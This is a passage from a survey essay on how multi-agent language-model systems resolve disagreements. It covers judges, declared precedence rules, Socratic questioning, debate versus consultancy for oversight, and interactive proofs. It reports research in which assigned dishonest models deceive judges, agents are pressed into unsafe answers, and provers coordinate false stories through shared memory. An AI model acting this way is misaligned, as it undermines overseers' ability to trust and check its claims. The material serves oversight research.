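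Other studies disagree about whether a judge improves on a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which a judge did better than majority voting when the agents could not reach consensus. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) had a language model read debate logs and decide whether to overturn the majority, and found that this gave worse results than leaving the vote alone. It attributes the failure to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. If that is right, a judge should differ from the agents in its training or its access to evidence, not only in its role.

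### The case for and against a single authority

The simplest argument for an authority is that a user needs one coherent answer, so something has to reconcile answers that contradict or complement each other, as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues point out in *AgentCDM*. A vote may not produce a single answer. Kaesberg and colleagues found that 59% of discussions ended without a decision under approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. The agents were so agreeable that they often voted for every answer.

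A single authority also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. A majority can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, so a vote may have no single justification to examine. An authority agent can be required to justify its decision. The agent can't bear responsibility as a person would, but the organization that appointed it can be asked to defend the appointment.

The main argument against letting the authority agent decide alone is that its errors pass straight into the result. Zhao and colleagues tested an "informed dictator", an agent that reads every other agent's answer and analysis and then decides alone. On MMLU, the dictator beat a simple vote when the agents ran on GLM-4-9B (70.6% to 67.7%) or Qwen-2-72B (72.1% to 68.6%). With Llama-3-8B, it did slightly worse than the vote (65.2% to 66.5%). With Mistral-7B, it scored 50.9%, compared with 59.9% for the vote and 59.4%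 for a single agent working alone, so reading the other answers had made the decision worse.

The method of deciding also affected the scores. The dictator's prompt asked only for a final judgment. Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt modelled on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique for evaluating rival explanations. The decider lists the possible answers, gathers the evidence, and marks each piece as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each answer. It then provisionally picks the answer with the least evidence against it and looks for objections to that choice. With this method, Mistral-7B scored 61.2% and Llama-3-8B 68.4%, both better than the vote.

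These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes over priorities. For factual disputes, it suggests that an authority agent should have both the power to give a verdict and a procedure for reaching it. A procedure may not remove every bias. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* warns, for example, that a judge may favor an answer because of its position in the list.

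### How an authority sways other agents

An authority can also affect the result before giving a verdict, by changing what the other agents say. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in *Belief in Authority*. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, in 12 alternating turns. One had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine authoritative roles. Three of these roles rested on formal office (judge, foreman, management), three on personal respect, which the paper calls referent power (supervisor, leader, mentor), and three on expertise (specialist, expert, attorney).

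The researchers chose a task without a clear right answer, so that agreement would be less likely to mean both agents had found the truth. They recorded the authority's preference after its first turn and checked how often the ordinary agent shared it, both before the authority spoke and later in the conversation.

By the fourth turn, agreement in the GPT-4o tests on one of the two datasets had risen by an average of 10 percentage points for the formal offices, 18 for the respected roles and 14 for the experts. Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and respect sway agents more than office does. The DeepSeek R1 results on the same dataset support this less clearly, with rises of about 11 points for the formal offices, 9 for the respected roles and 8 for the experts. All three expert roles reached 100% agreement, but they had little room to rise because the ordinary agent already agreed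 with them at least 90% of the time before they spoke.

The authority had this influence only when it took a side. When GPT-4o played an authoritative role, it rated the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the role and dataset. In those cases the ordinary agent did not move towards neutrality, and agreement fell by more than 30 points by the fourth turn. When the authority preferred one text, agreement rose by 29 to 36 points on average, depending on the type of role.

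In a second experiment, the researchers took conversations between two ordinary agents, changed only the second agent's role name, and asked the agents for their preferences again. With GPT-4o on the other dataset, the second agent's early preference matched the first agent's opening preference in 91.3% of cases when both were ordinary, 65.0% when the second agent was called an expert, and 53.8% when it was called a judge. The label seems to make an agent hold to its own view, while the ordinary agent remains willing to change.

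This is some reason to prefer an authority that only asks questions, at least until it has to decide. If it states no position, the other agents have nothing to defer to, and it has no early opinion to defend when they answer. A modest title such as "moderator" might also help, since "expert" invites deference that the role doesn't need.

However, the experiment did not test this directly. Its neutral authorities discussed the texts and happened to rate them equally, rather than asking questions and withholding a view. An authority's questions can also reveal its position, as when it asks one agent for evidence five times and the other only once. A designer could limit this by having the authority ask both sides the same opening questions.

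### Rules declared in advance

SARC (Besanson, 2026), an architecture for agents that use tools in regulated settings, would give agents much less room to settle conflicts themselves. The system's designer writes each constraint in a form that software can check, and the system checks it at fixed points before, during or after an action.

Constraints can conflict. For example, one agent may be told to process as much as possible while another must use only fresh data, or one person may be able to approve a purchase that another can veto. SARC requires the system to flag the conflict and either apply a precedence rule declared before deployment or escalate. Besanson rejects letting agents negotiate a settlement in natural language because nobody could audit it.

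An audit here means checking mechanically that the record of what the system did matches the written specification. An auditor should be able to do this without access to the model or its prompts. If two agents negotiate a compromise, the auditor may have a transcript but has no declared rule to compare it with.

Each escalation constraint specifies how long the action remains reversible, and that window sets the time limit for a human to respond. If no human responds in time, the system blocks the action. Delegation can't expand an agent's powers, because each action may use only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of command. An authority agent in such a system could not approve anything the person who appointed it had no right to approve.

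This seems right for conflicts over permissions, where a persuasive agent should not be able to argue its way past a prohibition, but it depends on good rules. In Pandey's experiment, a precedence directive led one model to take more forbidden actions. Moving that directive from the prompt into software would enforce a bad rule more reliably. Besanson accepts the general point that a system can be auditable against the wrong specification.

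Precedence rules are also less useful for disputes over facts. A rule that ranks audited accounts above press releases would select one of the two revenue figures, but someone would still have to ask what each figure covers to discover that they describe different parts of the company. SARC's evaluation doesn't show which approach handles disagreements better, because it compared SARC on a simulated procurement task with methods such as output filters and after-the-fact audits, not with a dialogue between agents.

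### A log of commitments

A defender of dialogue can reply that a settlement reached in natural language can still be recorded. The protocol could keep a commitment store for each agent and log every change, along with the question that prompted it. The authority would then have to list the commitments its verdict relies on. An auditor could check that both sides still accepted those commitments at the end, and that the authority had not used a withdrawn claim or ignored an open objection.

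Such a log would also meet one of Besanson's demands, that the record preserve who did what rather than reduce it to "the agent decided X." Allen's system already keeps a similar record. Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani log the reasons given in the dialogue and require a human to confirm a conclusion before anyone adopts it.

The reply is good, but it answers only part of the objection. A log shows that an agent conceded a point, not that it had a good reason to. In the gem puzzle, a log would have recorded the mistaken copy's switch to the correct total as an ordinary concession. Someone also has to turn the conversation into log entries. If a language model does this, its misreadings will carry over into the audit, and Besanson is suspicious of any check that needs another call to a model. Having each agent enter its own commitments in a fixed form would reduce this problem, though an agent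 could still leave something out.

A complete log also can't give agents the right to settle a matter. Two planners might agree, with every step on record, to relax a safety requirement to improve performance. The auditor would know exactly how they reached the agreement, but the planners had no authority to relax the requirement. It therefore makes sense to let an authority agent use a logged dialogue to settle facts and inferences, and to leave permissions and priorities to declared rules or a human.

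## How a Socratic protocol between agents runs, step by step

The seven steps below are a reconstruction from published designs. None of those designs contains every step, so an experiment on any one design doesn't test the whole protocol.

1. Each agent answers alone and gives its reasons before it sees another agent's answer, as two models do in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). A separate check then establishes whether the answers really conflict. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives this job to a "strict consensus judge". Its prompt counts abbreviations and paraphrases as agreement, and a different name, date or number as disagreement.

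2. Each agent's claims go on record as commitments, and the claims it rejects go on record as denials. This comes from Allen's Elenchus protocol. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, automate the bookkeeping in a system called PERSUASIO. A language model labels each sentence as one of six moves (claim, why, since, question, concede or retract) and updates the speaker's list of commitments.

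3. The agents take turns as questioner and respondent, and each question concerns a single commitment. PERSUASIO has a similar rule. If a speaker supports a claim with several reasons, each challenge must pick out one of them.

4. The respondent answers the question, or refines, retracts or contests the commitment. The last three options are Allen's, except that a language model, unlike Allen's human expert, can't dismiss a tension by contesting it. A contested tension stays open for the authority.

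5. The questioning stops when the agents agree, when a full round changes nothing, or when they reach a fixed limit. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, use a similar rule for agents that negotiate software requirements: three rounds at most, or fewer if a requirement has almost stopped changing. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) instead trains a moderator to decide when to stop and which answer to accept.

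6. The authority rules only on what is still open. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2026), a supervisor decides only if the agents fail to reach a majority. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) scores each challenge and rebuttal. It holds no position, offers no arguments and cannot see the personas assigned to the agents, so it has less opportunity to favor a speaker over an argument.

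7. A log records the outcome, the commitments behind it and any dissent. QUARE keeps the reasons for each trade-off in a "negotiation trace". *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* records whom each agent agrees and disagrees with in each round, and why.

Step 6 is necessary because a protocol without an authority still needs a way to produce an answer when it reaches its limit, and the default can be arbitrary. For instance, under the consensus rules in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, the system adopts the first agent's solution if time runs out.

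In pseudocode, the protocol looks like this:

```
answers = each agent answers the task alone
if the answers do not conflict: return the shared answer
record each agent's commitments and denials

repeat until the agents agree, a round changes nothing, or the limit is reached:
    choose one commitment that the disagreement depends on
    ask its owner one question about it
    owner answers, refines, retracts or contests
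    if the reply evades the question: ask once more,
        then mark the commitment "undefended"
    update the record and add any new tension

for each issue still open:
    fact or inference: the authority rules, citing recorded commitments
    policy: the authority applies a declared rule or asks a human

log the outcome, the reasons and any dissent
```

### A worked case: the database migration

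Suppose a company wants to move a production database to a new system. Agent A says this can go ahead because restoring from backup is quick if the migration fails. Agent B says it should not go ahead. The example and its numbers are invented to show how each step works.

B asks A about the word "quick", one question at a time. A answers that the backup restores at 200 GB an hour, that the database holds 1,200 GB, and that a restore must finish within 4 hours.

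A's recorded commitments are now the three figures and the claim that a restore is quick enough. But restoring 1,200 GB at 200 GB an hour takes 6 hours, 2 hours longer than the window allows. B records a tension between these four commitments and asks how A would resolve it.

A still has to decide which commitment to give up. The original claim would hold if the restore ran at 300 GB an hour, if the window were 6 hours, or if A had to restore no more than 800 GB. A can't choose the rate or the window, because they depend on the backup system and the company's requirements. But it can change the plan, so it proposes restoring only the 600 GB of critical tables, which takes 3 hours.

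A's position is now consistent, but B still objects that a partial restore isn't good enough. Both agents accept the same speed figures, so more questions about speed won't settle this. They disagree about how much of the database must be back within 4 hours. That is a policy question, so it goes to the authority.

The authority first looks for a declared rule. Suppose the company requires critical tables back within 4 hours and everything else within a day. The remaining 600 GB would take another 3 hours, so A's plan meets both limits. If the rule requires the whole database within 4 hours, the plan fails. If there is no rule, the authority should refer the question to whoever is responsible for the service, and the log might read:

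```
Settled:    a full restore takes 6 hours; the window is 4 hours
Withdrawn:  "a full restore is quick enough" (A)
Proposed:   restore 600 GB of critical tables first, in 3 hours (A)
Open:       is a partial restore acceptable?
Ruling:     no declared rule; referred to the service owner;
            migration on hold
Dissent:    A would go ahead with the partial-restore plan
```

The human who reads this log has a much narrower question to answer than "should we migrate?" A judge who read only the opening statements would have seen the word "quick" but no figure to check it against.

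### Early systems: SocraticAI and SocraSynth

Two early systems used the Socratic name, but the evidence for both is case studies. *The Socratic Method for Self-Discovery in Large Language Models* (Yang and Narasimhan, 2023) presented SocraticAI, a Princeton project with three agents running on GPT-3.5. Two of them, Socrates and Theaetetus, discuss a problem, and the third, Plato, proofreads the discussion. The agents can run Python code, query the calculation service WolframAlpha and ask the user for clarification. No agent has authority over the others, and Socrates and Theaetetus talk until they agree on a final answer.

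In one demonstration, the agents had to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4 had failed to do this in an ordinary chat, even after the user pointed out its mistakes. The SocraticAI agents wrote a program that tried the possible combinations and found 2 × (3 + (4 + 5)). But only SocraticAI could run code, and the answer came mostly from the program's search, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of dialogue. In another demonstration, the agents tried to estimate the density of connections in a fly's brain, but the conversation reached its length limit before they had an answer.

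*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) has two models argue opposite sides of a question under a human moderator, who sets the topic and tone but contributes no arguments. A "contentiousness" setting starts at 0.9, and the system divides it by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals. The rebuttals end when the setting falls to 0.1 or when the arguments start to get worse. These numbers allow at most 12 rounds. The models then make closing statements, and humans make the final decision.

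The Socratic part of SocraSynth is mostly the scoring, in which other language models evaluate what the debaters have written but do not question them. These models identify the main claim in an argument and the reasons given for it, then rate how well each reason supports the claim and how credible its source is. They do the same for the opposing reasons and combine the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. If a reason is itself a conclusion from another document, they can repeat the procedure on that document.

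One case study was a debate about regulating language models in academic research. Three models scored it twice, with the roles of argument and counterargument reversed the second time. The pro-regulation side won five of the six comparisons and tied the other, although Chang describes it as winning all six. In a medical case, Google's Bard diagnosed jaundice and GPT-4 diagnosed hepatitis from the same symptoms. Bard conceded after two rounds, accepting that jaundice could be a symptom of hepatitis. The symptoms came from a dataset of 4,921 patient records, but Chang does not report how often the method reached the right diagnosis for those records.

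### A mentor that only asks questions

*MotivGraph-SoIQ* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to a Socratic exchange. A "researcher" agent proposes an idea for a scientific paper, and a "mentor" agent asks whether the idea is new, whether it is feasible, and why the method should work. The mentor may not suggest solutions or look anything up. The researcher can search the literature, consult a graph of known research problems and solutions, and revise the idea. The mentor can end the exchange before the round limit. It also makes the final decision to accept or reject the idea, so one agent both questions and judges.

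Lei and colleagues tested the system on 100 topics from papers at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They also removed the mentor, the graph or both. Without the mentor, the researcher revised its own ideas. Without the graph, it received the text of papers instead. These are the scores from an automated reviewer for ideas by DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Novelty | Experiment | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
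| Mentor and graph | 8.39 | 8.64 | 8.70 |
| Graph only | 7.45 | 7.76 | 8.08 |
| Mentor only | 8.00 | 8.36 | 8.68 |
| Neither | 7.71 | 8.19 | 8.47 |

The mentor raised the novelty score by 0.94 points when the researcher had the graph, but by only 0.29 without it. In human ratings, the gains were 0.75 and 0.05. Lei and colleagues suggest that the graph introduces unusual material, which lowers the quality of ideas unless a mentor criticizes them. If so, much of the mentor's benefit comes from fixing a problem the graph creates.

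The system also discards the ideas that the mentor rejects, so some of the gain may come from selection and not from better answers. The automated reviewer's scores may also be unreliable, because it rated the system's ideas as more novel than those in the conference papers (8.39 against 6.97), while human raters preferred the papers (7.08 against 6.45). The experiment measured the appeal of research ideas, not whether questions can settle a disagreement between two agents.

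### RedDebate: questioning compared with other formats

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful comparison because it runs the same models in several formats. Three models respond to prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. In the simplest format, each model answers once. In the second, each model revises its own answer. In "peer refinement", the models read one another's answers and revise. In "devil-angel", one agent attacks each answer and another supports it. In the Socratic format, another agent asks the models for evidence, examples or clarification, and looks for hidden assumptions and gaps in their reasoning.

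The discussions last three rounds. A separate safety model, LlamaGuard, labels every response as safe or unsafe, but no authority picks a winning answer. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for two trios of small open-weight models. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful content, and CoSafe contains less direct ones made during a conversation.

| Format | HarmBench, trio 1 | HarmBench, trio 2 | CoSafe, trio 1 | CoSafe, trio 2 |
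|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Self-revision | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Peer refinement | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Devil-angel | 24.9 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Socratic | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

The Socratic format had the lowest rate in every column. Its questioner, GPT-4o-mini, was not one of the debaters, so part of the gain could have come from adding a more capable model. Asad and colleagues tested this with a weaker open-weight questioner and still found an improvement. They also had models in the second trio answer each HarmBench prompt five times independently. On average, 42.7% of those answers were unsafe, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result.

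However, written rules did better than questions on the direct requests in HarmBench. When each model instead criticized and revised its own answers according to rules that people had written, error rates were 15.4% for the first trio and 8.3% for the second, well below the Socratic rates. On CoSafe, the rules did worse than the questions, with error rates of 8.1% and 11.2%. Perhaps rules work well when a request plainly falls under them, while questions help more when the danger is harder to see.

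Asad and colleagues then let the Socratic system learn from earlier failures by turning them into rules that blocked similar requests before the models could answer. This produced the lowest HarmBench rates, 3.6% and 0.2%. The result is another reason to use both methods, with questions to find a problem and a declared rule to stop it from happening again.

Some models also gave a short, safe answer at first, then an unsafe one when other agents questioned them further. The devil-angel format caused the most reversals. The Socratic format caused fewer, but took fewer steps to do so. Drawing out unsafe answers is useful when testing a model for weaknesses but dangerous in a system already in use, where a questioner should not press an agent to explain something it was right to refuse.

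### QUARE: negotiation under a moderator

QUARE deals with conflicts between goals. Five agents read a description of a software project and write requirements for it, each from a different point of view: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness or responsibility. A coordinator looks for pairs of requirements with similar wording. A language model then classifies each pair as duplicates, competing for a limited resource, or logically incompatible.

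One agent proposes a solution, the others criticize it, and a neutral moderator combines the proposal and criticisms into a new version. The criticisms are mostly objections rather than Socratic questions. After three rounds, a formula that weights the five goals settles any remaining conflicts. The weights are equal unless the project sets its own, so by default safety counts no more than efficiency.

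In the example that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, the safety agent would allow a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine and check its sensor data, while the efficiency agent would allow only 30. After three rounds, they agree on a fast check within 30 milliseconds for at least 99% of cases, and a thorough one within 500 milliseconds that runs separately when something looks wrong. The car keeps planning from the fast result while the thorough check runs. Agent A's proposal in the database case also splits the job into an urgent part and a part that can wait.

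This example is more favorable than the overall result. Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five software projects with GPT-4o-mini. Negotiation resolved 25.0% of the conflicts QUARE detected, and the rest went to the formula. MARE, an earlier system that they rebuilt for comparison, resolved 66.7% of the conflicts it detected. But QUARE detected 3.2 times as many, so its negotiation may have resolved about a fifth more in total (3.2 × 25.0 = 80, against 66.7).

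QUARE's requirements also covered 98.2% of the applicable clauses in industry standards, compared with 47.6% for MARE. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a later step that checks the requirements against the text of the standards. MARE has no such step, so the difference is not evidence that the negotiation improves coverage.

Software developers have begun to offer similar components. Nireus79's *Getting Started with Socratic Agents* describes a library of 19 ready-made agents. One of them, the "Conflict Detector", takes two agents' proposals and a list of criteria, such as performance and cost, and returns a combined solution. In the published example, it does this without first questioning either agent. Merging can work for two software designs, but "migrate" and "do not migrate" have no useful midpoint. The developer quotes accuracy figures without explaining how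 they were measured, so the post describes what the library is meant to do but doesn't establish that it works.

### How questioning fails, and what helps

A leading question supplies the answer it is meant to test. If B asks, "Couldn't you restore only the critical tables?", A can just say yes, and the plan will appear in the log as A's, even though A may not have thought it through. Socrates asks leading questions too. In the passage from Plato's *Meno* that Yang and Narasimhan quote as a model, he teaches a boy geometry, and half of the boy's replies are just "Yes" or "Certainly".

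A prompt can forbid some of this. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) describes a programming tutor that asks students short questions about concrete facts, such as when a loop ends. The tutor must not reveal the correction or confirm an answer too early, and a separate step evaluates the student's reply. Agents could follow the same rules and also be required to include something in each answer that the question did not contain, such as a figure, a source or a calculation.

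The agents may also never question the weak premise. In another SocraticAI demonstration, the user asked for the sum of a spreadsheet row whose number was the 21st prime. The agents checked what the user meant by "sum" and whether the result had to be exact, but they assumed that the 21st prime was 71, when it is 73. They then fixed several errors in their code and correctly added up row 71. None of them questioned the number, though they could have checked it with WolframAlpha.

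To guard against this, the protocol can list the commitments that the conclusion depends on and keep the case open until someone has checked each one. In the database case, A's plan depends on the rate of 200 GB an hour. If the true rate is below 150 GB an hour, even the 600 GB of critical tables will miss the window. A has only reported the rate, so B should ask for the result of a recent test restore. The list includes only premises on record, so it will omit any assumption that both agents make silently, such as that the backup files are readable.

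Evasive answers are easier to handle because a third agent can look for them. In *STEMMA* (2026), a system that questions models about their own identity, a reviewer agent reads each reply. If the model avoids the question, the reviewer explains what is missing and has the questioner ask again. PERSUASIO instead requires a speaker who is asked "why?" to give a reason or withdraw the claim. The protocol above combines the two by allowing one follow-up and then marking the commitment as undefended. The authority should not rely on an undefended commitment in its ruling.

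It is better not to let the respondent decide whether it has answered. Robinson and colleagues collected 192 political debates between people and language models, in which a speaker lost by conceding or by withdrawing its original claim. Readers found all nine versions of the models more persuasive than any of the 13 people. But when the researchers ranked the debaters by wins and losses, a person came first and the models no longer dominated. Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded, so some may have placed higher in the second ranking just because they were more stubborn. Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing these results with a neutral adjudicator's.

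Questioning can also go on forever, since any answer to "why?" can be met with another "why?" A limit on turns prevents this, and PERSUASIO declares a draw if neither side has won after 40 turns. But a limit alone can cut off a useful line of questions or leave time for many useless ones, so it also helps to agree in advance on what can end a chain of questions, such as a measurement, a source document or a declared rule. If A produces the log of last week's test restore, B can ask whether the test used the same hardware, but it can't then ask why anyone should trust logs. If the agents reach the limit, the issue should go to the authority as unresolved, so that neither side gains by stalling.

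Finally, questions add expense and delay. The database case would take about 17 model calls: two first answers, one check that they conflict, three calls for each of B's four questions (asking, answering and reviewing the answer), B's last objection and the ruling. Getting two answers and a judge's ruling would take three calls. The extra calls are easy to justify when agents disagree about a production database, but not when they disagree about the name of a variable.

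Stopping early can save many model calls. In RedDebate, three models answering for three rounds produced 3,600 responses on HarmBench, not counting any questioner. Ending each discussion once all three gave safe answers would have removed 1,686 of them. But some of the discarded rounds contained mistakes the system could have learned from, and without those lessons, the error rate of a version with memory rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. A protocol could also make fewer calls by skipping questions that would not change the conclusion and using a calculator for steps like dividing 1,200 by 200. It should use its remaining calls on the premises where an error would do the most harm.

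## A judge who questions one model, and what the answers prove

The simplest way for a judge to supervise a model is to question it, which researchers call consultancy. The model, or consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge asks as many questions as seem useful before deciding whether to believe it. No second model argues back. People already do something similar when they question a chatbot about something they can't check themselves.

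In the Socratic protocol's terms, the judge is both questioner and authority, and the consultant is the respondent. The consultant is less flexible than Laches because, in experiments, the researchers assign it an answer that it has to defend to the end.

### Human consultants who hid the evidence

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and first tried it with people as both judge and consultant. The judge saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, one of them correct. Only the consultant could read the story. The consultant could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, so a consultant could lie about the story but not misquote it. Half the time, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer.

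A real model would probably be right more than half the time, but the researchers wanted a worst case, in which a model has learned from human ratings to sound truthful without being truthful.

The judges were right in 74% of 96 consultancies and 84% of 154 debates on the same kind of question. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues then looked for the cause of each wrong verdict. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants in general quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, and revealed more of it overall (5.8% against 3.5%), but they chose which passages to quote. A debater can produce a passage that a dishonest opponent left out, whereas the judge in a consultancy has to guess that it exists and ask for it.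 Some judges managed this by careful questioning, but it would be harder with a larger body of evidence or a cleverer consultant.

Judges in the human consultancies would also have scored better, on average, by asking nothing and giving each answer a 50% probability. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Answering 50–50 at once would have scored −1, and they averaged −1.24.

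Judges did better with GPT-4 as the consultant, reaching 80% accuracy. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell, whereas judges were left in doubt when it was honest but unconvincing. This is worrying for an oversight method, because consultancy worked better with a poor liar than with a skilled one.

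The comparison with debate was not perfectly controlled. The researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and all 19 participants worked for one university. But a larger study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar result. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from AI advisors, and debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%. Most troubling, people with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong about a claim both before and after the exchange became more confident, by 20.0% after consultancy with a single advisor and 9.9% after debate.

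### Interactive proofs

In a consultancy, the judge's accuracy depends on how well the consultant lies. Computer scientists have studied a kind of questioning in which it doesn't. In an interactive proof, a concept from 1985, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The proof must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
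- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with some small probability.

Soundness must hold against every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet, so an experiment can't establish it. The 40% figure above shows how often some student debaters fooled a judge, but a better liar might do so more often.

An example shows how a weak verifier can do this. Suppose a prover tells a color-blind judge that two balls have different colors, though they look identical to the judge. The judge hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks, "Did I swap them?" If the colors differ, the prover always knows the answer. The judge can become convinced that they differ by repeating the test, because if the colors were the same, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row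 is 1 in 1,024.

This works because the prover can't see the coin and each question has a known chance (one half) of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover answers.

In 1992 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games, where a full answer would cover more lines of play than anyone could read. Shamir's result means that a verifier with little time can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning one prover it doesn't trust.

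### Questioning two provers separately

The verifier can check even more by questioning two provers that cannot communicate once the questions begin. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that the class of problems with such proofs, MIP, equals NEXP. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, so the verifier may not have time even to write one down. Computer scientists believe NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE. Adding a third prover doesn't let the verifier check any more problems.

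A single prover hears every question, so it can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones, whereas separate provers must answer without knowing what the other has heard. Suppose two agents both report that last week's test restore of a database succeeded. The judge could ask one when the test started and finished, and the other how long it took. If there was no test, their answers will match only if they prepared that detail or guess well.

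In the theory, the provers can even agree on a complete false story in advance, but the questions are designed so that any such story will probably fail. Ordinary questions don't protect against this, and two copies of one model may tell the same false story without agreeing on it first, because they share the same training.

If the provers can exchange messages during the questioning, they are in effect a single prover, and the verifier loses the advantage of having two. AI agents often share memory, a message log or a set of files, so a judge who wants independent answers has to cut off access to all of these before asking the first question.

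### Claims that rest on human judgment

Shamir's theorem applies to problems with an exact mathematical definition, but whether every passage of a legal contract is acceptable depends on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats this kind of task as a computation that consults an oracle, a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. The oracle could be a human expert or a database such as the web. The proof that IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations with an oracle. One solution is to add a second prover, as in debate.

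Chen and colleagues keep the single prover and restrict the claims instead. Most of their protocols require the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check only a sample of the answers. If changing up to 1% of them doesn't affect the result, the number of checks is a constant multiple of 100, however many answers the full computation uses.

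Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every judgment doesn't mean much. A designer can also add robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This argument seems right for a claim like "most of these summaries are accurate." It is less convincing for "this contract contains no unacceptable clause," because one bad clause makes the claim false. Asking five lawyers about each clause would make each judgment more reliable, but the verifier would still have to find the bad clause. Chen and colleagues themselves cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle, because the verifier has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

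### Which answers count as evidence

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory of interactive proofs to a person who questions a language model. This person can make mistakes, unlike the verifier in a classical proof.

Their main rule is that an answer counts as evidence only if it comes with a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. Answers to requests for clarification don't count, because a model may clarify a false claim just as well as a true one, but they can help the person decide what to check next.

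In their example, a model says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer picks that pair, the check fails whatever the model says. Asking about the topics of the two sessions would not check the requirement.

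The organizer keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most q, each pass multiplies the value by 1/q. The organizer rejects the schedule after any failed check and accepts it when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable risk of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the value must reach 20.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that this rule keeps the risk at or below δ whatever strategy the model uses, even if it adapts its answers to the conversation. When a claim is false, the value grows by a factor of 1/q with probability at most q and otherwise falls to zero. As in a fair bet, its average never rises above the starting value of 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

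### A schedule with 20 requirements

Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random check misses the problem with probability 0.95. If the organizer draws from the whole list every time, the chance that n checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 checks. If the schedule breaks five requirements, each check misses with probability 0.75, and 11 checks are enough. But the organizer doesn't know how many requirements are broken, so the safe assumption is that there is only one.

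More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and the model always supplies the right records, a correct schedule has a 0.55 probability of passing all 59 checks (0.99⁵⁹) and a 0.90 probability of passing 11. These are the rates the theory can guarantee, since it assumes that any mistake could lead to a rejection.

| Plan | Misses one broken requirement | Misses five | Correct schedule survives |
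|---|---|---|---|
| 11 random checks | 56.9% | 4.2% | 90% |
| 59 random checks | 4.8% | under 0.1% | 55% |
| All 20, once each | 0% | 0% | 82% |

The two middle columns assume that the organizer makes no mistakes, and the last column assumes 99% reliability. At 99% reliability, 59 random checks would leave a risk of 5.002%, so the organizer would need 60 to get below 5%. Going through the list once would leave a risk of at most 1% and take about a third of the work of 59 random checks.

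Random checks make more sense when the list is too long to go through, but they may not provide enough evidence either. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work through an example of a schedule with 100 requirements. The organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly and picks a random requirement in only one round out of five, following up on the conversation in the others. Reaching the 5% target would take 1,663 passed checks, or 332 if every check were random. An organizer with time for only 20 rounds could never accept the schedule, even if it were correct.

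### A more powerful check

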